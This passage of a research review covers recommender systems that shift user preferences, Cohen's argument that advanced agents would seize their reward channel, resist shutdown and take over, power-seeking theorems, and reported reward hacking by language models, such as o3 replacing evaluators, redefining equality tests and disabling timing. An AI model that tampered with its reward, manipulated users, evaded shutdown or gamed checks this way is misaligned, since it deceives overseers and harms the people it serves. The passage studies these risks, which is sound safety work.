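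Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured how much value users lose through such shifts, as judged by tastes other than the shifted ones. In their simulation a user's taste is an angle on a circle. Users start near 130° and gradually adopt tastes that they expect the recommender to serve well. Users with tastes near 80° or 270° choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. The researchers compared three recommenders. A short-sighted one maximised immediate engagement, and a second used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. The third used reinforcement learning too, but was also rewarded for choices that the user would have valued with their initial tastes, or with the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

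| Tastes used to value the user's choices | Short-sighted | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with the extra terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tastes users had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Plain reinforcement learning got the most engagement by driving users to one region of the circle, where they chose things they would initially have valued at about zero. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less. The third recommender has by far the highest column total, as expected, since it was trained to maximise that total. Its engagement was about 30% lower than with plain reinforcement learning, which is more informative than its high total.

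A real company can't observe users' tastes, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 short records of what simulated users saw and chose. Recommenders trained and scored with this model ranked in the correct order. But the model's estimate of the column total for plain reinforcement learning was 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36, so a company relying on it would have underestimated the harm.

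In both simulations, the researchers decided how recommendations change people. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change them. The simulations therefore show that ordinary training can find and exploit such an effect where it is strong and consistent enough, but they can't show how strong it is in real people or whether a recommender could detect it among everything else that changes a person's mind.

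### Initial, present or final preferences

The table of tastes does not settle which row a recommender should maximise. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show that each choice causes problems. They model a person's "cognitive state", θ, which covers the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how the person evaluates things. The agent's actions can change θ and therefore the reward function.

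In the main example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob currently scores each showing at −100, but as a conspiracy theorist he would score it at +100. Suppose showing him nothing always scores 0, and there are ten steps.

| Preferences that score every step | Always showing conspiracies | Never showing them |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 10 × (−100) = −1,000 | 0 |
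| Present at each step | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | 0 |
| Final | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 0 if Bob never changes |

Scoring each moment by the preferences Bob has at that moment favours converting him, although he would have refused at the start, because nine good steps outweigh one bad one. A recommender that maximises clicks over time uses roughly this scoring. The rule seems natural because Bob is the one living through each moment.

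People are often better judges of an experience afterwards, which is a reason to use final preferences. But this gives the agent even more freedom to influence Bob, because his objections no longer count once he has changed his mind. The agent can gain by changing his preferences even if there is only one step. Carroll and colleagues think that the usual way of training language models on human comparisons resembles this objective, since people judge a reply after reading it.

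Using Bob's initial preferences gives the result most people would want for him, but only because of what those preferences happened to be. If he had begun as a conspiracy theorist, the recommender would keep him one, and if he then lost interest in conspiracy theories by chance, it would draw him back in against his new wishes. Retraining the recommender on his current preferences might not help, because by then he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

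An agent that maximises a person's initial preferences can even have an incentive to change them. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet and to remain one, even though he is then unhappy at every step.

The mathematics can't show which of Bob's selves is right. The same numbers could describe a child who dislikes piano lessons at first and later loves playing, and many people would side with the child's later self. Carroll and colleagues conclude that deciding which influence is legitimate requires a moral judgement.

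Making the agent more short-sighted doesn't avoid that judgement, though it does remove some incentives to change people, because doing so often lowers reward at first. If influencing someone loses 1,000 reward once and gains 1 per step afterwards, it increases total reward only over more than 1,000 of those later steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for a simple class of models, which is that if average reward is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a long enough horizon makes the change optimal. But a short horizon can encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait gets a click today but erodes the user's trust, and only an agent with a longer horizon takes that loss into account. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

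Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The most cautious allows only policies that every reward function the person could come to have rates at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, the only such policy is doing nothing. They find that all eight objectives either permit influence that seems wrong or forbid too much. A tutor or therapy chatbot that never influenced anyone would be pointless. The examples are tiny and show only that each objective can fail, not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

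### Leaving preferences out of the score

A designer who doesn't want to say which preferences are best can use a path-specific objective. Like the reward for predicted clicks, it gives the agent no credit for effects that come from changing the person's preferences. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops this method for "delicate" parts of the world, meaning those that are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, such as a person's political views.

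To calculate the agent's score, the designers first choose a default action, ā, and work out how the person's preferences would develop after it. Call the result Z(ā). They then score every candidate action a by the utility

U(a, Z(ā)),

in which everything else responds to a but the preferences follow the course they would have taken under ā.

In Farquhar and colleagues' illustration, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The delicate variable is the person's position, so the path-specific agent values the short way as if the person were still blocking it, and therefore takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent will take the short way. A recommender with this objective wouldn't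 try to radicalise anyone, but it would serve extreme content to users who had become radical, even if its own recommendations had radicalised them by accident.

To use the method, designers have to decide what is delicate and which default is acceptable, then predict how preferences would develop under that default. The most principled way to predict this is to simulate the whole system under a trusted policy. Cruder ways are to apply a rule about how preferences usually drift, or to assume they stay as they are now. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that, under a fixed model of the user, someone who became interested in politics on their own would still see hardly any political content.

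Real users respond with the preferences they actually have, so even a perfect experiment can't measure the whole score once effects build up over several steps. Farquhar and colleagues therefore calculate the score in a simulator or rely on further assumptions.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, treating users' interests as delicate and loyalty as something the system could try to influence. All three ways of predicting preferences slowed but did not stop the drift in users' interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. In this simulation people become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations change their interests, and an accurate recommender changes them faster because it shows the same topics more often. It remains an open question what can withstand such unintended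 influence. Farquhar and colleagues hypothesize that political views might, since those views already face pressure from many sides.

Carroll and colleagues' 2024 criticism applies even if the predictions are perfect. Scoring an assistant by the preferences people would have had without it means accepting those preferences as good enough. The assistant gets no credit for helping someone want better things, and if Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant, this scoring still leads it to make him a poet.

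### Evidence from real platforms

The claim that real recommenders already change people's preferences to increase their reward is true only if both recommendations change preferences and an algorithm has learned to make those recommendations because the change raised its reward.

There is little doubt that the incentive exists. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook and other large platforms have begun to use reinforcement learning in their recommenders, usually with clicks, likes or similar measures as the reward. There is also some evidence for the first part. The polarisation rule in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation comes from work by Bail and colleagues, who reported in 2018 that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. Krueger and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Flaxman and Goel of 50,000 internet users in the United States, in which greater use of social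 media and search engines was associated with both more exposure to opposing views and greater ideological distance between users. This is a correlation, and people with stronger views may use these services more.

A better test is a field experiment that randomly gives some users a ranked feed and others a chronological one, then compares their opinions later. This would measure the platform's effect, but a large effect wouldn't show that the algorithm had learned to cause it. In Farquhar and colleagues' test, users' interests drifted even under random recommendations and under recommenders with no incentive to change them. A small average effect wouldn't rule out learned influence either, because an algorithm might target only the few people it can influence. Language models trained on simulated users' ratings learned to do this.

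Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of user tampering suggests a more direct test, which is to compare the policy an algorithm learned with the policy it would have learned from the same training if recommendations had no effect on preferences. In their simulation, if preferences were fixed, showing right-wing posts to a user already known to be left-wing would only lose clicks, so a recommender that does this must be exploiting its effect on preferences. A company could approximate the comparison by training one recommender on simulated users whose preferences change and another on simulated users whose preferences are fixed. It would need many runs of each, because two runs of the same training can differ by chance, and the result would be only as reliable as the simulation of users.

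The definition also covers behaviour that few would call tampering. For example, a recommender that withholds clickbait to keep its users' trust would behave differently if it had no influence over them. So when the two policies differ, someone still has to examine how.

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no one had yet measured the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice. Their 2024 paper cites clickbait as a documented case of undesirable influence that fits their analysis. Clickbait is weak evidence that an algorithm has learned to change what people want, because a recommender that predicts only the next click will also show clickbait if people already tend to click on it.

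## The general argument that capable agents will seize control of their reward

In most of the simulations so far, the researchers decided in advance what the agent could exploit. Ring and Orseau, for example, gave their agents a delusion box. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues more generally that a sufficiently advanced agent that learns its goal from reward will try to control how the reward reaches it. The paper tries to explain how an ordinary learning agent would find something like a delusion box for itself, and why that might be catastrophic for people.

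### A box, a camera and a sheet of paper

Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. The designers point a camera at the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Cohen explains in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* that the example removes the problem of measuring what people want and leaves only the problem of delivering the measurement to the agent.

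After a while, the agent has a long record of actions and rewards that two hypotheses could explain. The "distal" hypothesis is that reward is the number on the box, and the "proximal" hypothesis is that reward is the number the camera sees. Both fit the record equally well because the two numbers have always been the same.

The agent can test the two hypotheses by holding a paper marked 0.9 in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. The distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6, and the proximal one predicts 0.9. The agent receives 0.9, so the distal hypothesis mispredicts its rewards. No experiment could favour the distal hypothesis, because the agent receives only what the channel delivers. Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent can never separate the message from what the message is about. An agent that maximises reward will then try to control what the camera records, and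 the state of the world will matter to it only as a means to that end.

### Would an agent run the experiment?

The argument has six assumptions, which Cohen restates and defends in his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The first four lead to the experiment with the paper.

Cohen assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent will form hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as people do. For example, an agent probably couldn't outperform a human therapist without forming hypotheses about why a patient is depressed. A critic can accept this and still deny that the agent will form hypotheses about its reward, since it may not be trying to get reward. Cohen responds with the example of an agent that plays a series of new video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use the first few rounds of each game to find out what produces reward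 and the remaining rounds to produce it. This shows that a very capable agent must be able to investigate its reward, but not that it will care about reward in other settings.

The second assumption is that the agent understands what it stands to gain and lose by learning, and acts rationally on that understanding. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per step, controlling the camera's view would earn 1 per step if the proximal hypothesis is right, and the agent gives that hypothesis a probability of 1%. Testing the hypothesis takes one step and loses the agent at most 0.6. With 10,000 steps left afterwards, the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4 × 10,000 = 40, so the agent should run the test. With five steps left, the expected gain is only 0.02, which is too small to justify risking 0.6.

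Some capable agents wouldn't reason this way, and Cohen has designed one. His pessimistic agent keeps several plausible models of the world and judges each plan by the model that predicts the least reward. If one model predicts that covering the camera will bring no reward, the agent leaves the camera uncovered. Training that keeps an agent close to human behaviour could have a similar effect, because a person in the agent's place would be unlikely to try the experiment. Developers of language models already penalise departures from a model that imitates human text. But Cohen notes that OpenAI chose the strength of this penalty to get the best performance, and he expects developers to weaken it as reinforcement learning improves. He thinks ordinary progress will produce agents that run useful experiments unless someone deliberately prevents it.

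The agent must also not be strongly biased against the proximal hypothesis before it sees any evidence. Cohen accepts that a chess program probably would have this bias, because "the world is a chessboard and winning brings reward" is far simpler than a hypothesis about a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records who won. If every extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's starting probability, 10 extra bits make it initially about 1,000 times less likely, and 100 extra bits make it more than 10³⁰ times less likely. With 100 extra bits, the agent would not find the hypothesis worth testing over any realistic horizon.

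Cohen replies that an agent doing useful work in the real world needs to understand computers and cameras anyway, so a hypothesis that mentions them takes few extra bits. Developers will probably also start from models that have already learned about the world. One of his interviewers suggested covering the camera a few times during training and pressing a button to tell the agent that those rewards don't count. The proximal hypothesis then becomes "reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button", which still fits all the data. But it is slightly longer, and Cohen would like researchers to find out whether designers can make it long enough that the agent ignores it.

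The fourth assumption is that running the test loses the agent little reward, whichever hypothesis is true. Anyone who denies this has to claim that the agent could find no such test among all its possible actions, which Cohen thinks is a lot to claim about a brilliant agent. An agent with a short horizon is an exception, because even one wasted step takes up a large part of that horizon.

Another exception is an agent that knows it has stopped receiving rewards, because no test can help it. Cohen concedes that the paper should have stated separately that a test is possible. The agent would still have some belief in each hypothesis, and would maximise a weighted average of the reward under each. In the box example, it would put a paper marked 1 in front of the camera and guard it, but would also work to raise the number on the box. Cohen thinks the same is true of an agent that learns from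 the feedback people would have given under a safe policy, as Everitt and colleagues proposed. Since the safe policy never interferes with the channel, that feedback can't favour either hypothesis.

### From a covered camera to a takeover

Covering the camera is a poor plan if people can intervene. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 per step, but at each step there is a 1% chance that someone notices and switches the agent off for good. Over 10,000 steps, the agent can expect a total of about 100 from covering the camera, compared with 6,000 from honest work at 0.6 per step. If the agent could reduce the chance of being switched off to one in a million per step, covering the camera would earn about 9,950. The agent therefore has a reason to behave well until it can stop people from interfering.

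Cohen accepts this implication. He doubts that his argument applies to agents too weak to take over the world, because people would switch them off as soon as they did something that looked bad. This makes the argument hard to test, because a weak agent that leaves its reward channel alone may either not be pursuing reward or not yet be able to keep control of the channel.

The last two assumptions concern whether a stronger agent could succeed. The first is that an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably achieve something if nobody could conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules it out. Physical containment might provide such an argument. Cohen has designed a system in which a person and an agent work in a sealed room, and the agent maximizes only the rewards it receives before the door opens. The agent might manipulate the person, but it would have no reason to plan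 for what happens after the door opens. Cohen thinks this could work, but he doesn't expect many developers to accept the inconvenience unless the law requires it.

An off switch offers limited protection, even if the agent is indifferent to being switched off. Cohen points out that an agent might write a separate program to guard its reward channel, since a plan that stopped working whenever the agent went offline would be needlessly fragile. That program would keep running after the agent was switched off.

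The sixth assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one in a game that it is possible to win. Cohen agrees that taking over the world is hard, as the failures of many powerful groups suggest, and makes no claim about agents that are only as capable as people. Designers could set other advanced agents to guard against the first, but if those agents also learn their goals from reward, Cohen thinks they would accept an offer to have their own rewards secured in return for not interfering. Designers could instead give two agents directly opposed goals, but then safety would depend on neither ever gaining an advantage over the other.

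In Cohen's account, such an agent would harm even people who no longer threatened it, because it would compete with them for resources. It can always use more energy and materials to make its reward slightly safer, for example by building a defence against comets, and it would do so even to reduce the chance of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million. People need some of the same energy to grow food. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* presents this competition as conditional on two assumptions.

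One can accept that an agent would interfere with its reward but reject the claim that catastrophe would follow. Reducing a risk from one in a million to one in ten million adds less than a millionth to the agent's expected total reward. If reducing the risk carried even a one-in-a-million chance of a conflict in which the agent lost everything, the agent would be better off leaving people alone. Similarly, an agent that can count on a reward of 0.9 per step from honest work should attempt a takeover worth 1 per step only if its chance of success is above 90%. The argument for catastrophe therefore requires an agent that has a long horizon, is almost certain to win, and loses nothing by using more resources. An agent that didn't meet these conditions might still ruin its task by falsifying its reward.

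Cohen puts the chance of catastrophe at 39% or more if people build human-level AI. He gets this by subtracting the chances of three ways to avoid it from 100%, using figures he considers optimistic: 48% that people stop anyone from deploying dangerous agents, 3% that nobody is careless, and 10% that every dangerously advanced agent built by careless people breaks at least one of the argument's six assumptions. The last figure is low because a single agent that satisfies all six could be enough to cause catastrophe. These are his personal estimates and don't follow from the argument.

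### What an agent can't learn from its rewards

An agent that pursues the intended reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence of it might avoid the problem, but the no-free-lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues (2017) limits how much such an agent can learn. The proof uses the pair of worlds described earlier. A policy receives the same observed rewards in both worlds, so it acts the same way, but a true reward of r in one is 1 − r in the other.

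Suppose the policy earns a total true reward of G over t steps in the first world. It then earns t − G in the second. If the highest and lowest possible totals in the first world are M and m, the highest possible total in the second is t − m. The policy therefore falls short of the best possible total by

M − G in the first world, and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the second.

The two shortfalls add up to M − m, the shortfall of the worst policy, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m.

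For example, a robot can bake cakes or stand in the shower for ten steps, with M = 9 and m = 1. If it bakes and earns 7 in the first world, it falls 2 short of the possible 9. In the second world, where the shower is truly good and cakes are bad, the same behaviour earns 3, which is 6 short. A robot that earned 5 in each world would fall 4 short in both, and no policy can guarantee a smaller shortfall.

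The theorem adds to Cohen's argument by showing that an agent needs more than the right goal. Even an agent whose goal is to learn whether the 0.9 on the paper was a real reward can't find out from its rewards unless it knows something about how they can go wrong. The theorem doesn't predict that any agent will tamper.

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can still do badly when designers guarantee that some states are safe and that at most q of the others give false rewards. This holds even in an easy world where the agent can reach any state, stay there, and find plenty of states with high rewards. Suppose ten states aren't guaranteed to be safe, their observed rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and at most two of them are corrupt. After exploring, the agent settles in the state it considers best, for example the one with an observed reward of 1. But the agent would observe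 the same rewards if that state's true reward were 0.1 and the true reward of the state observed as 0.1 were 1. In that case, the agent gets 0.9 less than it could at every step and never finds out.

Learning becomes possible when the agent can also observe a state's reward from other states, as when the tomato-watering agent gets a report from outside the bucket. While in the kitchen, the robot might hear a story about showers or receive a person's careful evaluation of them. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. Like decoupled approval, it separates what the feedback is about from the agent's situation when it receives the feedback.

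Suppose a world has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state corrupts the agent's observations. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1), because either observation might be false. If an agent can instead observe both rewards from each state, and observes (0, 1) both times, the true rewards must be (0, 1), because any other values would require both states to be corrupt.

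The agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each one either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. With q = 2, for example, five states are enough, because at least three of them must show the true reward and the agent can take a majority vote. The agent must also be able to reach all the states it needs. Under these conditions, an agent that maximises expected true reward eventually loses almost no true reward per step.

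These assumptions are plausible for a faulty sensor, since moving to another room leaves the fault behind, but less so for a supervisor who makes the same mistake everywhere. Cohen objects more broadly that every kind of feedback has to reach the agent through something physical. An agent powerful enough to control all its sources could make the majority wrong, and its designers couldn't guarantee that any state was safe.

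### Keeping options open

Another argument for expecting agents to resist people doesn't depend on what the agents believe about reward. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alex Turner and colleagues showed that, in many environments, optimal policies for most reward functions keep more outcomes within reach.

Suppose an agent can let people switch it off, which leads to one final state, or keep running and then choose among three others. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways, each giving a different reward function. The switched-off state has the highest reward in 6 of these functions, and one of the other states has it in the remaining 18. An optimal agent therefore keeps running under three quarters of the reward functions, although none of them includes a separate reward for survival.

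The result requires the larger set of options to contain a copy of the smaller one, so that swapping the rewards of matching states turns a case that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger. The agent must also give enough weight to later outcomes. If the other three states took ten more steps to reach and each step halved their value, they would be worth about a thousandth as much, and being switched off would usually be better. "Most" means most ways of assigning rewards to states, but designers don't choose reward functions at random and could choose one of the six that favour shutdown. The result also depends on how one models the agent, since Gallow found no bias toward survival among randomly selected desires.

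The theorem supports the step in Cohen's argument from wanting a reward to securing it, because a switched-off agent has few options left. It doesn't show that the agent would have to harm anyone to keep its options. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* lists the paper among academic defences of concern about existential risk from AI, but the theorem alone doesn't establish such a risk.

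The theorem is also about optimal policies, and Turner himself has warned against assuming that trained systems have them. In September 2021, he told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, that maximising an objective seemed an unnatural way to get the properties people want from a transformative AI agent, a view he based partly on the theorem. By 2022, he was arguing that training generally doesn't produce agents that maximise their reward.

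### Does training make an agent want reward?

Turner's 2022 argument starts from the premise that reward can shape a policy without giving it a preference for reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever they see it put rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations that led the robot to recognise the rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. If none of those computations involved reward, there were no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen.

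Later, the robot may become clever enough to understand the button. By then, it chooses plans by how much rubbish they will put in bins. It can predict that pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing and turn it into a robot that leaves rubbish on the floor, so it doesn't press it. The realistic agent described earlier rejected a new utility function for the same reason. Quintin Pope adds that the robot might still want to seize control of the button, its reward channel, to prevent people from changing its goals, even though it doesn't want any reward.

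Proofs that a learning algorithm will find the optimal policy generally assume that the agent keeps trying every action. Turner replies that a sensible agent in the real world won't try every action, just as a person who knows what cocaine does can decide never to try it. He accepts that an agent that found the button early, before it had other goals, might become attached to it. In REALab, for example, the blocks were within reach from the start.

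Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward doesn't necessarily produce agents that want reward, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the only way to get reward is to reach a red door, training can't favour wanting reward over wanting to reach the door or wanting to reach red things. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet few people have that as their main goal.

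Cohen replies in Hear This Idea that evolution is a slow and crude optimiser. It could not prepare people for sperm banks, because it acted only on lives that people actually lived. A reinforcement learning algorithm with a model of the world can simulate thousands of situations in which reward does not coincide with the things that usually accompany it, and train the policy on them. This is a good reply where developers use such a method, but it is weaker where training covers only situations in which the two coincide.

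The two sides also disagree about whether human behavior is good evidence about artificial agents. The critics Cohen answers hold that the brain begins with no built-in goals and learns its values from its own reward signals. They argue that since most people don't devote their lives to stimulating their reward circuits, other reinforcement learners needn't do so either. Cohen objects that people have many innate desires, such as sexual attraction. If so, people are poor evidence about an agent that learns everything from reward.

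Some of the disagreement is about wording. Cohen describes a chess program as believing that reward comes from winning, while a critic describes it as simply wanting to win, but both predict the same behaviour. Cohen prefers his description because it draws attention to how strong a bias the program needs in order to ignore every other possible source of reward. In these terms, Turner expects training to create such a bias in many agents, which would make Cohen's third assumption false. The video games don't show who is right, because an agent could use the score to learn what a new game requires and still have no interest in changing the display.

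### Which algorithms, and which motives

Whether an agent seeks reward may depend on its algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes an exchange in which the writer gwern argued, against Turner, that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms treat reward as their target. The clearest case is an agent that predicts the reward of each plan and picks the plan with the highest. Turner accepts that an idealised planner of this kind would seek reward, and he thinks that how much of a system's computation goes into such a search while it is acting probably matters. His original argument was about algorithms that adjust a policy without using a model of the world.

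It may also matter whether the agent is still learning. *Two notions of a goal* points out that after training ends, an agent acts only on the motives it has already acquired, while a continual learner keeps acquiring motives as it acts. Cohen's argument best fits an agent that still receives rewards and can use them to revise what it thinks its goal is. A model that developers train and then freeze receives no further rewards in use, so it would learn nothing new from the experiment with the paper.

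Language models weakened one of Turner's arguments. He had assumed that an agent would have learned nothing about reward early in training, so training would reinforce other motives first. But a language model is trained on text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins. By 2025, Turner accepted that reinforcement learning might reinforce thoughts about reward from the start. He also thought that a model might learn from its training text that clever AIs seek reward, and then behave accordingly. He still expected that ordinary training wouldn't make reward a system's main goal.

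More recent work compares several possible motives instead of considering only reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a way to predict how strongly training selects for a motive. One first works out what actions the motive would lead to, then how much those actions would increase the motive's influence on the deployed AI.

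Suppose a coding model trains on 100 tasks. In 95 of them, the best way to get reward is to write what the user wants. In the other five, the model can earn reward only by using a trick to pass faulty tests.

| The model's motive | Tasks that earn reward |
|---|---|
| Write what the user wants | 95 |
| Pass the tests | 100 |
| Get reward | 100 |
| Gain influence later, and meanwhile do whatever training rewards | 100 |

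If each round of training multiplied a motive's influence by the share of tasks on which it earned reward, the first motive would fall to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of its original influence after 50 rounds. The other three would keep all of theirs. The faulty tests reduce the influence of the motive the developers wanted, but training doesn't favor any one of the remaining three over the others. This is why Cohen, Turner and people who expect almost arbitrary long-term goals can all correctly point out that an agent with the motive they predict would do well in training.

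If several motives earn equal reward, something other than reward must determine which one a model develops. Redwood Research suggests that reward-seeking is plausible because it is a simple goal that produces the right behaviour without extra steps of reasoning. But Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) argues that these properties also make other "fitness-seeking" motives plausible, where a model seeks something closely tied to being selected by training. These motives can lead to different behaviour outside training. If developers discarded every episode with signs of tampering, a model that wanted the reward signal itself might tamper anyway, while one that wanted its behaviour reinforced would not.

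Some people argue that training is most likely to produce a long-term goal because there are so many possible ones, and each would give a model a reason to cooperate in training. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model* objects that counting goals means little without evidence about which ones a neural network is likely to learn. Similarly, there are many more long programs than short ones, but a training method that favours short programs will still tend to find a short one. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* also acknowledges that the selection model doesn't cover how an AI's motives might change as the AI reflects on them.

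### What each side predicts

Cohen and Turner disagree about what an agent would do if it had to choose between a high reward for an unfinished task and no reward for a finished one. Cohen expects the agent to take the reward if it is advanced, plans far ahead and can protect the reward. Turner expects an agent that learned to tidy to choose the tidy room. He has proposed a public test of his view, which would go against him if researchers reported a system that tried to influence its reward signal and chose that signal over the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. The behaviour would have to come from ordinary training, without instructions or examples that encouraged it.

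Cohen could still be right after many results in Turner's favour, because he expects visible tampering to be a bad plan for any agent that people can still switch off. Evidence from weaker agents would count against his view mainly if those agents could safely gain from tampering, knew it, and did the task instead.

The selection model predicts that the answer will vary with how developers train and check their systems. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the main near-term danger as a model that tries to do well only where people can check its work. Such a model might write correct code when there are good tests but do careless safety research when there are none. Its motives might also change while it is in use, for example as copies influence one another, so a test before release could miss the problem.

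Tricks that earn reward in training don't show which of these views is correct. A model whose goal is reward and a model whose goal is only to pass the tests would both write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to give the model a way to change its recorded score without passing any tests.

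## What trained language models do

Developers now train and test language models in environments where a program scores their work, and the models can often access the scoring program, its tests or its answers. This gives them many chances to score well without doing the task. When a model does so, it helps to know whether it gamed a flawed test or tampered with the scoring itself, whether its written reasoning mentions the grader (the program or model that scores it), and whether it behaves the same way when nothing rewards it. Behavior without reward helps identify the cause because a model that pursues reward should stop once it knows there is none, while one acting from a learned habit may continue.

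### From flattery to editing a reward function

Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models that learn minor forms of gaming go on to more serious ones. They trained models in a series of increasingly exploitable environments, beginning with one that rewarded flattery, and then gave them a chance to rewrite their own reward function. Some models did so without having been trained to. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, put the rate of tampering at less than 1%. Denison and colleagues also found that neither retraining the models on behaviour without gaming nor training them to be harmless eliminated the tampering.

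Rewriting the reward function is tampering, whereas flattery only exploits a grader that favors it. The models had never been rewarded for rewriting this function, so they weren't repeating something that had worked there before. They may have learned a general habit of exploiting whatever they could, or they may have learned to pursue reward itself, and the result is consistent with both. Even a tampering rate below 1% would matter if training continued in an environment that rewarded tampering, because each success would make the next attempt more likely.

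The main criticism is that the researchers arranged the environments to lead the models from one kind of misbehaviour to the next, which ordinary training may never do. Uuk and colleagues advise caution about whether the experiment measures what it claims to and covers the whole problem, and whether its results would hold elsewhere. They rate the evidence for reward hacking in general as "weakly plausible", a label for the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the behaviour. The rating rests on this experiment and a 2025 study by Bondarenko and colleagues, in which reasoning models gamed their instructions. Uuk and colleagues searched for studies only up to August 2025 and left out most blog posts, so their review doesn't cover most of the evidence from models whose developers hadn't set out to teach them to cheat.

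### Models that patch the scorer

METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do on their own, found models manipulating their scores on programming and AI research tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) concentrates on o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program instead searched the scorer's memory for the answer the scorer had already calculated, and returned that. It also switched off the synchronisation needed to measure the running time, so the program seemed to finish almost instantly. In another task, o3 redefined the equality test so that any comparison with its output came out true. In a third, it replaced the evaluator with a function that reported success on every problem.

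Replacing the evaluator tampers with the function that computes the score, and disabling the timer's synchronisation tampers with that function's inputs. Copying the stored answer is closer to gaming, because it leaves the scorer unchanged.

o3 did something of this kind in 0.7% of its runs on one collection of tasks, HCAST. The rate was more than 43 times as high on a second collection, RE-Bench, which implies about 30%, and on one RE-Bench task o3 did it in every run. METR suggests that this may be because the model could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to get around and may have put the idea in play. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder. These figures come from a version of o3 that preceded the public one, and METR thinks it probably missed some cases.

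Older examples, like the boat that circled in a lagoon, involved agents that had no idea what their designers wanted. o3 often did know. When METR asked whether its plan for the graphics chip followed the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. METR also tried adding instructions to the prompt for one task, with 20 runs for each version. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reprints the results:

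| Instruction added to the prompt | Runs in which o3 planned to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Don't cheat | 80% |
| Don't reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

With 20 runs per row, the difference between 70% and 80% is two runs, so none of the instructions clearly helped.

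METR points out that its evaluations don't give o3 any reward for its score, so the model's cheating there may not mean that it put reward ahead of obedience. METR's explanation is that o3 learned to cheat in training, where cheating was rewarded, and did the same in evaluations that looked similar. In one task that supports this explanation, o3 often assumed that the answers to a set of programming problems were stored somewhere it could read, and wrote code to read them, although no such answers existed. A model that had often found stored answers in training might well do this out of habit. But a model that was aiming for a high score and was mistaken about its situation would do it too, so this behaviour alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

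### Hacking without an interest in reward

A clearer case of habit appeared in 2026, when several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins and gremlins. According to Rogero, OpenAI traced this to a reward model it had built to encourage a "Nerdy" persona. The reward model happened to score replies higher when they mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then used some of the resulting replies to train new models, which picked up the same habit. This is the simplest kind of gaming. A model that learned from those replies would mention goblins whether or not its own replies were rewarded, and there is no reason to think it had any view about reward.

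More harmful shortcuts can spread in the same way. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse training in which an automatic checker accepts or rejects each answer and the checker sometimes accepts wrong ones. Let p be the probability that the checker accepts an answer, and let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The probability of a correct answer is then p(1 − q). Training raises p, but correctness falls whenever

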